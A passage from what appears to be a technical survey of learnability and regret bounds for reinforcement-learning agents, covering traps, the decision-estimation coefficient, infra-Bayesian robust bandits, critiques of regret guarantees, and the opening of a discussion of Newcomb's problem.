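Ryabko and Hutter also study what an agent can achieve when there are traps. They consider the best average reward the agent can still obtain after each possible history, and define the worst-case value as the lowest of these. Under a condition similar to value-stability, one policy achieves at least this value in every environment of a countable class. If pulling B broke lever B but left A paying with probability 0.6, the guarantee would be 0.6. On the two-button machine it is zero, because the agent can't obtain any reward after the worst history.

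### Promises that take half the history to test

Ryabko and Hutter show that the requirement that d(k) grow more slowly than k cannot be relaxed to d(k) = k. Their example has two actions, a and b, and no randomness. Action a always gives a reward of 1. There is one environment for each s = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In environment s, action b gives a reward of 2 when the agent has taken a at least s times and its longest unbroken run of b exceeds the number of times it has taken a. Otherwise b gives 0. There is also an environment 0, in which b always gives 0.

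All these environments are recoverable. After k rounds of a in environment s, with k at least s, the agent can take b for the next k + 1 rounds and then collect 2 per round forever. But it earns nothing in the first k of those rounds, so its loss is proportional to k.

Suppose an agent wants to do well in all of them and tests b in three places, while the truth is environment 0.

| Times a taken before the test | Average reward before the test | Length of the run of b | Average reward after the test | Environments refuted |
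|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 11 | 0.48 | 1 to 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1,001 | 0.50 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 100,001 | 0.50 | 1 to 100,000 |

Each test refutes the hypotheses up to a certain s and leaves infinitely many unrefuted. To do well in environment s, the agent must at some point take a at least s times and then take b more times in a row than it has taken a. Until b pays, environment s looks the same as environment 0, so an agent that does well in every environment s must also keep making such runs of b in environment 0. After each run, it has taken b more often than a, so its average reward is below ½. This happens infinitely often, so the average cannot converge to 1, and no policy is self-optimizing for the class.

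An agent can space its tests further and further apart, so that its average rises closer to 1 before each test. It then achieves the best upper average, as the theorem about recoverable classes guarantees, but its average also falls back to ½ infinitely often.

With discounting, however, the same class is learnable. If γ = 0.9999, roughly 10,000 rounds matter. The agent takes a 100 times and then b 101 times. If b has given a reward by then, the agent stays with it, and otherwise it returns to a forever. If environment 0 is true, the agent loses about 0.01 of a possible value of 1 by testing b. The policy does badly if s is above 100, but for γ closer to 1 the agent can take a more times before its single test, for example about √(1/(1 − γ)) times. As γ approaches 1, the test then takes up a vanishing share of the horizon, and the policy eventually does well for any given s.

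The two definitions give different results because this agent knows its horizon. It tests once, early, and then gives up on the promised rewards it has not reached. A policy that must work for all time cannot give up on any of them. A single test at the start is enough for any finite number of these environments, but no schedule of tests is good enough for all of them, so the theorem about finite subsets fails for long-run averages.

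The delay before a promised reward can also depend on the agent's horizon, so that no early test exists. For example, under one hypothesis, a stove burns the agent's hand the first 1/(2(1 − γ)) times the agent touches it, and turns things to gold from then on. For γ = 0.9999, that means 5,000 burns. These touches carry about 39% of the total weight of all rounds, and this share stays the same as γ approaches 1. Testing the hypothesis wastes that share of the agent's life if it is false, but not testing it forgoes the gold if it is true. If the number of burns were fixed, at 10,000 for example, their share of the total weight would tend to zero. The definition of learnability excludes the hypothesis whose number of burns depends on γ, because an environment in the class may not change with γ.

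### Where the conditions are too strict

Value-stability is sufficient for a countable class to be learnable, but not necessary. If we remove environment 0 from the example, no member of the class is value-stable, yet one policy is self-optimizing for all of them. The agent alternates between longer and longer runs of a and b until b pays, and then takes b forever. It knows that b will pay eventually, so it never has to reject that hypothesis. In the original example, the same tests were harmful only because environment 0 was also possible.

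Countability is not necessary either, as the lever machines show, but it cannot simply be dropped. One example is the class of all infinite sequences of zeros and ones, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction of the next bit. Each sequence is a passive, value-stable environment. But for any deterministic policy, some sequence differs from its prediction in every round, so no deterministic policy learns the class.

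Passive prediction is simple enough that one version of the question has a complete answer. In *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, Lu considers a learner who receives an item in each round, predicts whether its label is 0 or 1, and then sees the true label. A fixed hypothesis from a known class determines all the labels. The learner succeeds if the number of errors has a finite bound, which may depend on the true hypothesis but not on the order of the items.

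Lu proves that a learner can succeed if and only if the class of hypotheses is a countable union of classes with finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the number of errors an opponent can force if they can choose the items one by one and delay choosing the true hypothesis. More exactly, it is the greatest depth of a tree of questions, each depending on the previous answers, such that every possible sequence of answers agrees with some hypothesis in the class. Lu's condition is the same whether an opponent chooses the items or they are drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

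For instance, suppose each hypothesis labels a single real number c as 1 and all others as 0. There are uncountably many hypotheses, but a learner who always predicts 0 makes at most one error, because that error reveals c. Now suppose each hypothesis instead labels every number from c upwards as 1. An opponent who has not yet chosen c can keep asking about a number in the middle of the remaining interval, so any infinite set of these hypotheses has infinite Littlestone dimension. The learner can still succeed if c must be rational, because the class is then a countable union of single hypotheses, but not if c may be any real number, because the class is then not a countable union of classes with finite Littlestone dimension.

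The proof that learning succeeds gives an algorithm that runs a separate predictor for each of the component classes, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In each round, the algorithm adds each predictor's errors so far to its class number and follows the predictor with the lowest total. If the true hypothesis belongs to class k, which has dimension d, predictor k's total never exceeds d + k, so the algorithm only follows the first d + k predictors and makes at most (d + k)² errors.

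The method relies on the true label, which lets the learner score every predictor, including those it did not follow. An acting agent doesn't get this kind of feedback. In the example with a and b, the agent must take b for half of its history to find out whether b would have been rewarded.

Learning with Bayesian methods is also easier when the learner only predicts. According to *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, for any predictor and any class of hypotheses, however large, some Bayesian predictor has a total loss after n rounds that exceeds the first predictor's by at most an amount of order log n. The statistician still has to find the prior that achieves this.

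For acting agents, Ryabko and Hutter left open which conditions are both necessary and sufficient, and how far one can go beyond countable classes.

### The price of information

A class is either learnable or not, but some learnable classes are much harder to learn than others. In *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021), Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin introduced a measure of this difficulty, the decision-estimation coefficient, which is based on how much regret an agent must accept to get information that separates the hypotheses.

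The theory assumes that each round starts afresh. On a lever machine, the agent decides in each round which lever to pull. In an environment with memory, it chooses a policy for a whole episode, after which the environment resets, so a trap lasts only until the episode ends.

In each round, the agent has an estimate E of the environment, such as a weighted mixture of its hypotheses, and picks a decision a from a probability distribution p. For a hypothesis M, let V_M be the best expected reward and f_M(a) the expected reward of a. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions u and v is

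h²(u, v) = 1 − Σₒ √(u(o) · v(o))

It is 0 if they are equal and 1 if no observation is possible under both. The coefficient for a credit λ is

min over p, max over M, of E[ V_M − f_M(a) − λ · h²(M(a), E(a)) ]

where the expectation is over decisions drawn from p. An opponent picks the hypothesis that is worst for the agent. The agent pays for its regret but gets a credit of λ for each unit of evidence that would show its estimate to be wrong. If the coefficient is small, the agent can always find a way to act that either loses little reward or reveals a lot.

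Take the class of H and R with H as the estimate. The levers differ only on B, where the squared distance between 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.4. Suppose the agent pulls B with probability p. If H is true, it loses 0.5p and gets no credit. If R is true, it loses 0.3(1 − p) and gets a credit of 0.4λp. The best choice of p makes these two net losses equal:

p = 0.3 / (0.8 + 0.4λ)

With λ = 10, the agent pulls B with probability 0.0625 and the coefficient is about 0.031. The coefficient falls roughly as 0.375/λ as the credit grows.

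The agent must give up more reward to gain information on a machine with 100 levers, where one lever always pays and the others never do. If the estimate is that no lever pays, only pulling the right lever contradicts it. The agent can do no better than choose a lever at random, which on average loses 0.99 and earns a credit of λ/100. With λ = 10, the coefficient is 0.89, nearly thirty times as high as for H and R. The credit covers the loss only when λ reaches 99.

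To turn the coefficient into a bound on regret, the agent uses the minimizing distribution p in every round. By definition, its expected regret in a round is at most the coefficient plus λ times the expected squared distance between the truth and its estimate. The distances can add up to only so much. Suppose there are N hypotheses and the estimate is their mixture, with equal starting weights and updated by Bayes' rule. The mixture gives every history at least 1/N of its true probability, so even a bettor who knows the truth can never have more than N times their initial wealth after betting against the mixture. Their expected log-wealth is at most ln N. The squared Hellinger distance never exceeds the relative entropy, so the distances also add up to at most ln N on average. Over T rounds,

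expected regret ≤ T × (largest coefficient over possible estimates) + λ ln N

For H and R, ln N is 0.69. Over a million rounds, the best credit is about 740 and the bound is about 1,000 units of reward, or a thousandth of a unit per round. The bound is much larger than it needs to be, since an agent that follows R's advice until the evidence counts against it loses only a unit or two. The bound is loose because it assumes the worst possible estimate in every round, while a few pulls of B are enough to settle the question.

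The coefficient also gives lower bounds, which no algorithm can beat, but they don't exactly match the upper bounds. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) explains that the lower bound captures only the difficulty of exploring, while the ln N term in the upper bound comes from estimating the whole model. An agent may not need the whole model to act well, so one response is to estimate only what matters for choosing actions, such as the reward each policy would earn. The paper still describes the gap between the bounds as largely unresolved. It also warns that if an opponent may change the environment in every round, the coefficient often becomes too large to give useful bounds for environments with memory.

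*Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) replaces the credit with a constraint on the opponent, who may choose only hypotheses that the agent's decisions would barely distinguish from the estimate. The agent minimizes its worst regret against those hypotheses. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) studies lower bounds, which show how hard a problem is. The classical statistical methods for proving them give bounds that are too loose when the learner chooses what to observe. The paper brings these methods into one framework that allows for such choices, and uses it to characterize which bandit problems are learnable.

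## Learning hypotheses that give only sets of probabilities

The learning results so far assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true, down to the probability of every observation. An agent may be unable to hold such a hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that the physical world is far harder to compute than any agent in it, so a class containing an exact description of it would be intractably large. Other agents add to the difficulty. Kosoy and Pathak describe two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against every strategy in the class may lie outside it, so a player who learns well can make the other player's assumption false.

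A partial hypothesis, such as the mechanic's claim that lever B pays with probability at least 0.7, can be true without describing most of the world.

### Robust bandits

A robust bandit is a bandit whose hypotheses are partial. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* calls it an imprecise bandit. As before, nature picks a distribution from the credal set for the agent's action. Regret measures how far the agent's reward falls short of V*, the highest expected reward that a single action guarantees. The agent knows the class of hypotheses but not which one is true.

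The thesis gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights every day. One road runs from a residential neighbourhood to the beach, another from the same neighbourhood to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. An action fixes the lengths of the red and green phases at the two crossings. The observation is the number of trips on each road, and the reward is minus the total time drivers spend waiting at red lights.

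A hypothesis gives the expected number of trips on the third road and the expected total number of trips out of the neighbourhood. It leaves open how the residents divide between the beach and the cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films showing or the traffic lights.

Suppose that each phase can last from 20 to 60 seconds, and that the true traffic is one unit of trips out of the neighbourhood and 0.2 units on the third road. If every phase lasts 20 seconds, a driver has an even chance of meeting a red light and then waits 10 seconds on average, so the expected wait is 5 seconds per crossing. Drivers on the third road pass two crossings, so the total expected wait is 5 × (1 + 2 × 0.2) = 7, however the residents divide between the beach and the cinema. No other setting guarantees a lower total. If the city instead gives the cinema road 60 seconds of red and keeps the other phases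 at 20 seconds, the total is 6.5 when everyone goes to the beach and 24 when everyone goes to the cinema.

An ordinary bandit algorithm assumes that each setting of the lights has a fixed distribution of results, but here the distribution changes with the residents' habits. Algorithms for adversarial bandits allow the rewards to change from round to round, but they need either few actions or rewards that depend on the action in some regular way. The rewards here may not be regular, since drivers might all switch roads when one phase passes a certain length. The thesis gives an algorithm whose regret in this example grows roughly as the square root of the number of days.

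### Why the agent need not find the true hypothesis

Several partial hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose the class contains, for many values of b, the hypothesis that B pays with probability at least b and A with probability 0.6. If B really pays with probability 0.9, the hypotheses for 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are all true, and no bettor can reliably gain against any of them. An agent with low regret under every hypothesis in the class has low regret under the one for 0.9, so it earns about 0.9 a round or more. Appel and Kosoy note that, in general, such an agent does at least about as well as the best guarantee under any true hypothesis.

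A false hypothesis can also go unrefuted for a long time without doing harm. Suppose Nature may choose any probability from 0.7 upwards that B pays, but chooses 0.9 for a million rounds. During those rounds, the agent cannot distinguish this machine from one on which B always pays with probability at least 0.9, but it still earns 0.9 a round by pulling B. If Nature then drops to 0.7, each pull of B adds on average 0.15 nats of evidence against the false hypothesis that the probability is always at least 0.9. A bettor who starts with fresh money at that point typically refutes it in about 20 pulls.

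The agent therefore needs to learn only enough to get the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. Choices that Nature could make but never does have no effect on the agent's reward.

### A few actions

When there are only a few actions, a simple rule for ordinary multi-armed bandits is enough. The agent usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and tries the others more and more rarely. Let a* be the action with the best guarantee, V*, meaning that each try has an expected reward of at least V* whatever Nature picks. After many tries, the average reward of a* is almost certainly no lower than V* minus a small error. The agent stops favoring any other action whose average falls below that of a*, so every action it has relied on has averaged about V* or more. The agent's overall average is therefore also about V* or more, apart from the shrinking share of tries spent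 experimenting.

Nature might try to mislead the agent with high early rewards. Suppose B pays with probability 0.7, while A may pay with any probability, and Nature makes A pay on its first 1,000 pulls and never again. The agent stays with A until its average falls to 0.7, which takes another 429 pulls. By then A has paid 1,000 units in 1,429 pulls, or about 0.7 a pull. This is the rate B guaranteed, so the early rewards have made up for the later pulls that paid nothing.

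Kosoy and Pathak observe that with finitely many actions, the problem reduces to an adversarial bandit. Before each pull, Nature's strategy determines what it would pick after each possible action, and whatever the history, its pick after a* must give an expected reward of at least V*. An agent that does nearly as well as the best fixed action in hindsight therefore gets nearly V* a round. Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, achieves this. It keeps a weight for each action and draws actions roughly in proportion to their weights. When an action yields a reward, Exp3 increases its weight, by more if the action was unlikely to be drawn. Its regret grows roughly as the square root of the product of the number of actions and the number of rounds.

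This bound is useless for the traffic lights, which have infinitely many settings. To learn about settings it has never tried, the agent needs hypotheses that link them to settings it has tried.

### Learning which outcomes are possible

Kosoy and Pathak link the actions by linear equations. An action x and an outcome y are now points in two balls, which may have many dimensions, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis consists of equations

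Cy + Bx + d = 0

with its own matrices C and B and vector d. After action x, Nature may choose any distribution of outcomes whose mean y satisfies the equations. The hypotheses about traffic have this form too, since they fix the expected trips on the third road and the expected sum of trips to the beach and the cinema. (The algorithm below doesn't cover the traffic example itself, because the waiting time isn't linear in the lengths of the phases.)

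The agent combines an action x and a mean outcome y into one vector w = (1, x, y). The equations require w to lie in a linear subspace, which the agent has to learn about. The agent can learn only what Nature shows it, but Kosoy and Pathak explain that "we do not need to learn directions that the adversary never uses".

Without noise, each new mean outcome would add a direction to the known part of the subspace. With noise, the agent instead keeps an ellipsoid of vectors that it considers possible,

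{w : wᵀV⁻¹w ≤ 1}

where V is a matrix that starts out so small that the ellipsoid contains no possible outcome of any action. The algorithm divides the game into blocks of n rounds.

1. For each action, the agent finds the mean outcomes whose vectors lie in the ellipsoid. If an action has none, the agent chooses that action.
2. If every action has some, the agent gives each action a score, which is its lowest reward over those outcomes, and chooses the action with the highest score.
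3. It repeats the chosen action for the whole block and averages the n outcomes.
4. If the vector for this average lies outside the ellipsoid, the agent adds wwᵀ to V, which enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Otherwise it leaves the ellipsoid alone.

The choice is optimistic because the ellipsoid contains only outcomes like those the agent has seen. The worst of these is usually better than the worst Nature could produce, so the score is either too high or nearly right.

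Suppose a city learns about traffic in this way and has seen only days when everyone went to the beach. It gives the cinema road 60 seconds of red and has a total wait of 6.5, which is better than the guaranteed 7. If everyone then goes to the cinema for a block of days, the total wait rises to 24 a day, and the average for the block falls outside the ellipsoid. After the update, the ellipsoid allows for cinema days, and the city can go back to phases of 20 seconds. If everyone had kept going to the beach, the city would never have learned that cinema days were possible, but it would not have needed to, because its wait would have stayed at 6.5.

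Averaging works even if Nature changes its choice in every round of a block. Each round's mean satisfies the equations for the same x, so the average of those means does too. The average outcome differs from this average of means only by noise of size about 1/√n, so the ellipsoid stays within about 1/√n of the true subspace.

If a block causes no update, its average outcome lies in the ellipsoid, so its average reward is at least the score of the chosen action. That score was the highest, and is at least V* minus about 1/√n. The block loses at most about √n. A block that causes an update may lose an amount proportional to n, but each update more than doubles the determinant of V, so the number of updates grows only with the logarithm of n. The total regret is at most about

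n + T/√n

up to logarithmic factors, and n = T^(2/3) makes this about T^(2/3).

The logarithmic bound on the number of updates is weak at moderate lengths. Suppose the action has one coordinate and the outcome has two. A million rounds contain 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds, and the determinant argument allows up to 76 updates, so it rules out very little. A trillion rounds contain 10,000 blocks, and the argument allows up to 132 updates.

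### From T^(2/3) to √T

The block algorithm wastes rounds when an action goes badly wrong before the block ends. Kosoy and Pathak's second algorithm can stop a block early. It scores an action by the lowest value, over all outcomes in the ball, of the reward plus a penalty λwᵀV⁻¹w, which grows as the vector w moves away from what the agent has seen. Outcomes that nature hasn't yet used therefore still affect the score, but less than those it has.

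The agent recalculates the block's average outcome after every round. It updates V and starts a new block when the number of rounds in the block times wᵀV⁻¹w, computed from the average outcome, reaches 1. A block can end within a few rounds if an outcome is very surprising, or last for the rest of the game if outcomes match expectations. Regret is about λ per block plus about 1/λ per round, and there are about log T blocks. With λ = √T, total regret is about √T, again up to logarithmic factors.

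No algorithm can improve on √T regret by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already force regret of that order. Kosoy and Pathak credit GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T.

The algorithm in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* had achieved √T regret for a larger class of problems, but with no bound on its computing time. Both of Kosoy and Pathak's algorithms run in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds. The difficult step is finding the action with the best worst case, which is a maximum over minima. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to turn the inner minimum into a maximum. This leaves a single maximisation with a few quadratic constraints, which a known algorithm can solve as precisely as necessary.

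Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would also give efficient algorithms for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape when an outcome is one of finitely many kinds and its mean is a list of probabilities. Another replaces the ball of actions with a shape with many flat faces. A third lets the equations multiply the unknown parameters, the action and the outcome together. In each case, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis cannot efficiently find its best action unless all those other problems have efficient solutions. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best action is easy but learning is hard. These results don't affect a machine with a few levers, where Exp3 needs little computation.

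### Paying for information about credal sets

Appel and Kosoy extend the decision-estimation coefficient to partial hypotheses, with two main changes.

The first change is to the distance between the estimate E and a hypothesis M. After action a, this is now the squared Hellinger distance from E's distribution to the nearest member of M's credal set. If E gives B a probability of 0.9, the distance to the hypothesis that B has a probability of at least 0.7 is zero, because that hypothesis allows 0.9. The distance to the hypothesis "at least 0.95" is about 0.005.

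The second change is to the regret. A hypothesis gives only the worst reward of an action, and Nature may be kinder than that, so they subtract the reward that the estimate predicts. With a credit of λ per unit of squared distance, the coefficient is

min over p, max over M, of E[ V_M − f_E(a) − λ · h²(E(a) → M(a)) ]

where V_M is the best reward that M guarantees, f_E(a) is the predicted reward of a, and the expectation is over actions drawn from p.

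The agent then needs an estimate that is close to the true hypothesis and also predicts rewards well. In the ordinary theory, the first property implies the second, but with credal sets it does not. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, and the actual reward is 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 is at distance zero from the hypothesis but overestimates the reward in every round.

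Appel and Kosoy solve this with a prediction market, which sets odds for every observation after every action. Each hypothesis has a bettor, whose wealth is multiplied after observation o by

√(m(o)/E(o)) + h²

where E(o) is the market's probability for o, m is the nearest member of the hypothesis's credal set and h² its squared distance from E. The bet is fair at the market's odds, since the expected value of the square root is 1 − h². If the hypothesis is true and the odds are far from its credal set, the bettor gains on average whatever Nature picks. The market chooses its odds so that the total wealth of all bettors stays the same, whatever happens, so no bettor can go on gaining for ever. With 100 hypotheses, the expected squared distances from a true hypothesis add up to at most 8.3, with probability at least 0.95, however long the game lasts.

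Another bettor, the pessimist, gains whenever the market predicts too much reward. If the market kept predicting 0.9 for an arm that gave 0.8, the pessimist's money would grow by a factor of about e⁸³ over a million rounds. The market doesn't contain that much money, so its prediction has to fall. Overestimates of reward total at most about 4,100 units over the million rounds, again with probability at least 0.95. The announcement *new paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory* compares this method to Garrabrant induction, a theory in which traders bet on mathematical statements.

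Appel and Kosoy use a version of the coefficient that limits the expected squared distance to ε². It gives a nearly complete test of which classes are learnable with regret of at most T^c for some c < 1. A class is learnable in this sense if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the agent can estimate well enough, and it is not if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. The bounds on regret are looser than in the ordinary theory. For a coefficient that shrinks as √ε, regret is at most about T^(3/4) and at least about T^(1/2), ignoring the effect of estimation.

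### Hypotheses that recommend an action

Appel and Kosoy also treat environments with states, in which the agent plays many episodes of fixed length. Each hypothesis gives a credal set for the next state and reward after every action in every state. The class of all such hypotheses is infinite-dimensional and too large for their estimator, so they use a much simpler class instead.

Each of the simpler hypotheses specifies one recommended action for each state and step of the episode. After the recommended action, the expected reward plus a stated value for the next state must be at least some constant. After any other action, the hypothesis places no constraint on what happens.

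Replacing a hypothesis with a simpler counterpart loses nothing important, as the mechanic's hypothesis shows. Under that hypothesis, A pays with probability 0.6 and B with probability at least 0.7. Its simpler counterpart is "pull B, and expect at least 0.7", with no claim about A. If the first is true, so is the second, and both guarantee 0.7. An agent with low regret under the second therefore has low regret under the first. Appel and Kosoy prove that every hypothesis in the large class has such a counterpart.

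The hypotheses in Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's auction also made no claim about actions they didn't recommend, but they promised a reward only for the current round. Here a hypothesis also gives values for the next states, so it can recommend an action that gives no reward now but leads to rewards later in the episode.

Appel and Kosoy's method has regret of at most about H√(S³AT) for S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, under a limit on the total reward per episode. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). The method isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient algorithm can match the √T growth.

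Kosoy has proved that an agent can learn some classes of hypotheses even without resets between episodes. It is enough that each hypothesis has finitely many states, which may be hidden, and that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever Nature picks from the credal sets. For example, if a door opens with a probability between 0.01 and 1 each time the agent pushes it, the agent will need at most 100 pushes on average to get through. If the probability can be as low as 0, Nature can keep the door shut for ever, and the condition fails.

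The theorems about finite subsets of a countable class and about Bayes-optimal policies carry over to partial hypotheses. For these hypotheses, a Bayes-optimal policy maximizes the weighted average of worst-case rewards.

### A small implementation

An infra-Bayesian agent uses partial hypotheses and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind, for problems without states and with finitely many outcomes.

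The agent stores a finite list of evaluators, each consisting of a probability distribution over histories, a scale and an offset. To value a policy, the agent calculates its expected reward under each distribution, multiplies that by the scale and adds the offset, then takes the lowest result. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds to each offset the reward those histories would have brought, so that the plan that was best before the observation remains best afterwards.

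If the designer gives weights to several hypotheses, this agent averages over them as a Bayesian would. Without weights, it assumes the worst of them. With a single evaluator, taking the worst case makes no difference, and in four test bandits the agent's choices and regret were identical to a Bayesian agent's.

In a second test, arm 1 gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change in every round. The agent always pulled arm 2, which guaranteed a reward probability of at least 0.4. It would have done so no matter how often arm 1 had given a reward, because its one hypothesis allowed arm 1's probability to fall to 0.3 at any time. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that are easy to beat, because they were certain that each arm's probability was at a particular end of its range. They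 acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have pulled arm 2.

The most informative test used two arms that paid with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent didn't know which was which. Some worlds were safe, but in the risky ones the better-paying arm occasionally lost the agent 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent gave weights to the two orders of the arms but not to the two kinds of world. The two types of Bayesian agent each started with a fixed probability that the world was risky. The greedy type always took the action with the highest expected reward, and the other used Thompson sampling.

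| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Agent's prior for risky | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |
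| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5% |

These figures fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the dangerous arm. Pulling that arm is then 9.6 units worse on average than pulling the other, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically made one dangerous pull in a risky world. In a safe world it typically took the worse arm 99 times out of 100, losing 0.4 each time.

Whether that caution helps depends on how common risky worlds are. The higher-reward arm gains 0.4 a pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so an agent choosing one arm for the whole run should avoid it if more than 4% of worlds are risky. If 1% of worlds are risky, always pulling it would lose about 10 units a run on average, compared with about 40 for the infra-Bayesian agent. The agent with no prior did well in the first five rows because its worst case happened to be the usual case.

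The infra-Bayesian agent treated "safe or risky" as a single partial hypothesis and avoided the arm that could have shown which was true, so longer experience would not have helped it. With two separate hypotheses, a learning agent would test that arm in a long enough game. But refuting the risky hypothesis at level 0.05 takes about 300 pulls without a catastrophe, so no agent could have done it in 100 rounds. Aryal and colleagues say that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time, and that they have yet to extend the method to multi-step problems or large sets of hypotheses.

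### Policies that the guarantee fails to exclude

A low-regret guarantee puts a lower bound on the agent's reward but does not constrain how the agent behaves when its reward is above that bound. One critic of the theory has used this to construct foolish policies that pass every test.

In the critic's example, the agent sees a 0 or a 1 in each round, which its actions don't affect, and loses 10 units whenever it sees a 1. Action X adds nothing to its loss and action Y adds 1, so Y is always a mistake. The foolish policy takes Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and switches to X for good when the pattern first breaks. If the observations are independent with fixed probabilities under every hypothesis, the pattern soon breaks and the policy has low regret under all of them. But if the observations always alternate, the policy takes Y forever.

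The foolish policy still has low regret under partial hypotheses, even though Nature can now choose to alternate. Suppose each hypothesis confines the probability of a 1 to an interval. If the interval stops at 0.99 or below, Nature can keep the pattern going for only about 200 rounds on average. If it goes higher, Nature can do more damage by showing a 1 nearly every time. The agent then loses almost 10 a round, compared with only 6 when Nature alternates, including the loss from Y. The worst case therefore never includes the pattern, which keeps the policy's regret low. A real environment isn't trying to do harm, however, and may well alternate.

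A larger class removes some of these failures, and here partial hypotheses do better than ordinary ones. Suppose the policy takes Y while the 1s fall exactly on the square-free numbers, those not divisible by any square above 1. No finite-state hypothesis with ordinary probabilities predicts that sequence. But a simple partial hypothesis predicts a 0 in every round whose number is divisible by 4 or 9, and leaves the other rounds to Nature. If Nature shows a 1 in all of those, the agent loses 6.67 a round. If the 1s follow the square-free numbers, a foolish agent loses 6.08 a round plus 1 for taking Y, or 7.08. The foolish policy therefore has a regret of about 0.41 a round under this hypothesis, and no policy that learns a class containing it can fail in this way. The critic considers this a real improvement, but doubts that anyone can say which class would be rich enough for the real world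 and still small enough for an agent.

Choosing the best policy under a prior doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the observations spell out in Morse code, "take Y until round 1,000 and you will see 1,000 zeros". This proves false, and a new message predicts 10,000 zeros after round 10,000, and so on. If the prior favours hypotheses in which such messages are true over other explanations of the code, the agent can keep following them for about 18% of its horizon. A prior that favours simple hypotheses might prevent this, with or without credal sets. The critic finds the cases with and without credal sets very similar, though an argument like the one about the square-free numbers might give more hope for credal sets.

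The second objection is that, after good luck, low regret no longer requires an agent to avoid harms it has learned about. Consider an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, and that assumes the worst about everything it has no model of. When things go badly, it leaves the stove alone, because a burn would push its reward below the guarantee. Then it finds a coin and the sun comes out, which together raise its reward by more than a burn would lower it. Its reward would now be above the guarantee even if it touched the stove. For example, if the guaranteed reward is 0, the luck adds 2 and the burn subtracts 1, then touching the stove leaves the agent with a reward of 1, and its regret is negative.

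The critic considered adding hypotheses that limit how bad the rest of the world can be, such as "I lose at most c per round on average from everything except the stove". The difficulty is choosing the period to average over. A limit on every 100 rounds fails in a world where good and bad spells keep getting longer. A limit over the agent's whole discounted life would depend on the discount factor, which is not allowed under the definition of learnability.

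Kosoy agreed, in an online exchange, that the regret guarantee alone doesn't stop the agent from touching the stove. But a natural algorithm with such a guarantee would be optimistic. From time to time it would pick a hypothesis that fits the observations and follow the best policy for it. It would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile, provided that the "best policy" was sensible.

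That condition excludes policies that are best only in the worst case. Suppose a bad observation adds a loss of 1, a good one adds none, and action b adds 0.1 more loss than action a. An agent that knows nothing about the observations should always take a. The policy "take a, but take b after a good observation" does equally well in the worst case, because every observation is then bad and the agent never takes b. Kosoy wanted a stronger standard that only the first policy would meet, but found it hard to state. The second policy is sensible under a narrower hypothesis, in which taking b brings good observations. Two such hypotheses can both be true, and in general no single policy is best for both.

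Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent may have to touch the stove sometimes. A rich enough class always contains a hypothesis under which touching the stove has a benefit the agent hasn't noticed, so the agent can never finish learning that stoves burn. An agent with a perfect model of its environment could stop, but then it would never be pleasantly surprised. The critic accepted that this might be unavoidable but still found it strange that a change in the weather could remove a guarantee about the stove.

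## When observations depend on the policy and not only on the action

So far, an environment's response has depended only on the history and the agent's latest action. Some environments also respond to what the agent would do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A transparent box, A, holds $1,000, and an opaque box, B, holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only B or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a predictor studies the agent and puts the million in B if it expects the agent to take only B.

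Whatever B holds, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking B alone. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, therefore recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking B alone, because it ranks each action by the reward an agent should expect on learning that it had taken that action. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) extended both theories to agents that alternate between actions and observations, and found one natural way to do so for causal decision theory and two for evidential.

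### A test in the repeated game

Suppose the agent plays repeatedly and sees what B held after each round. Under hypothesis P, the predictor knows the agent's probability p of taking B alone and fills B with probability p. Under hypothesis C, B is full exactly when the agent takes B alone.

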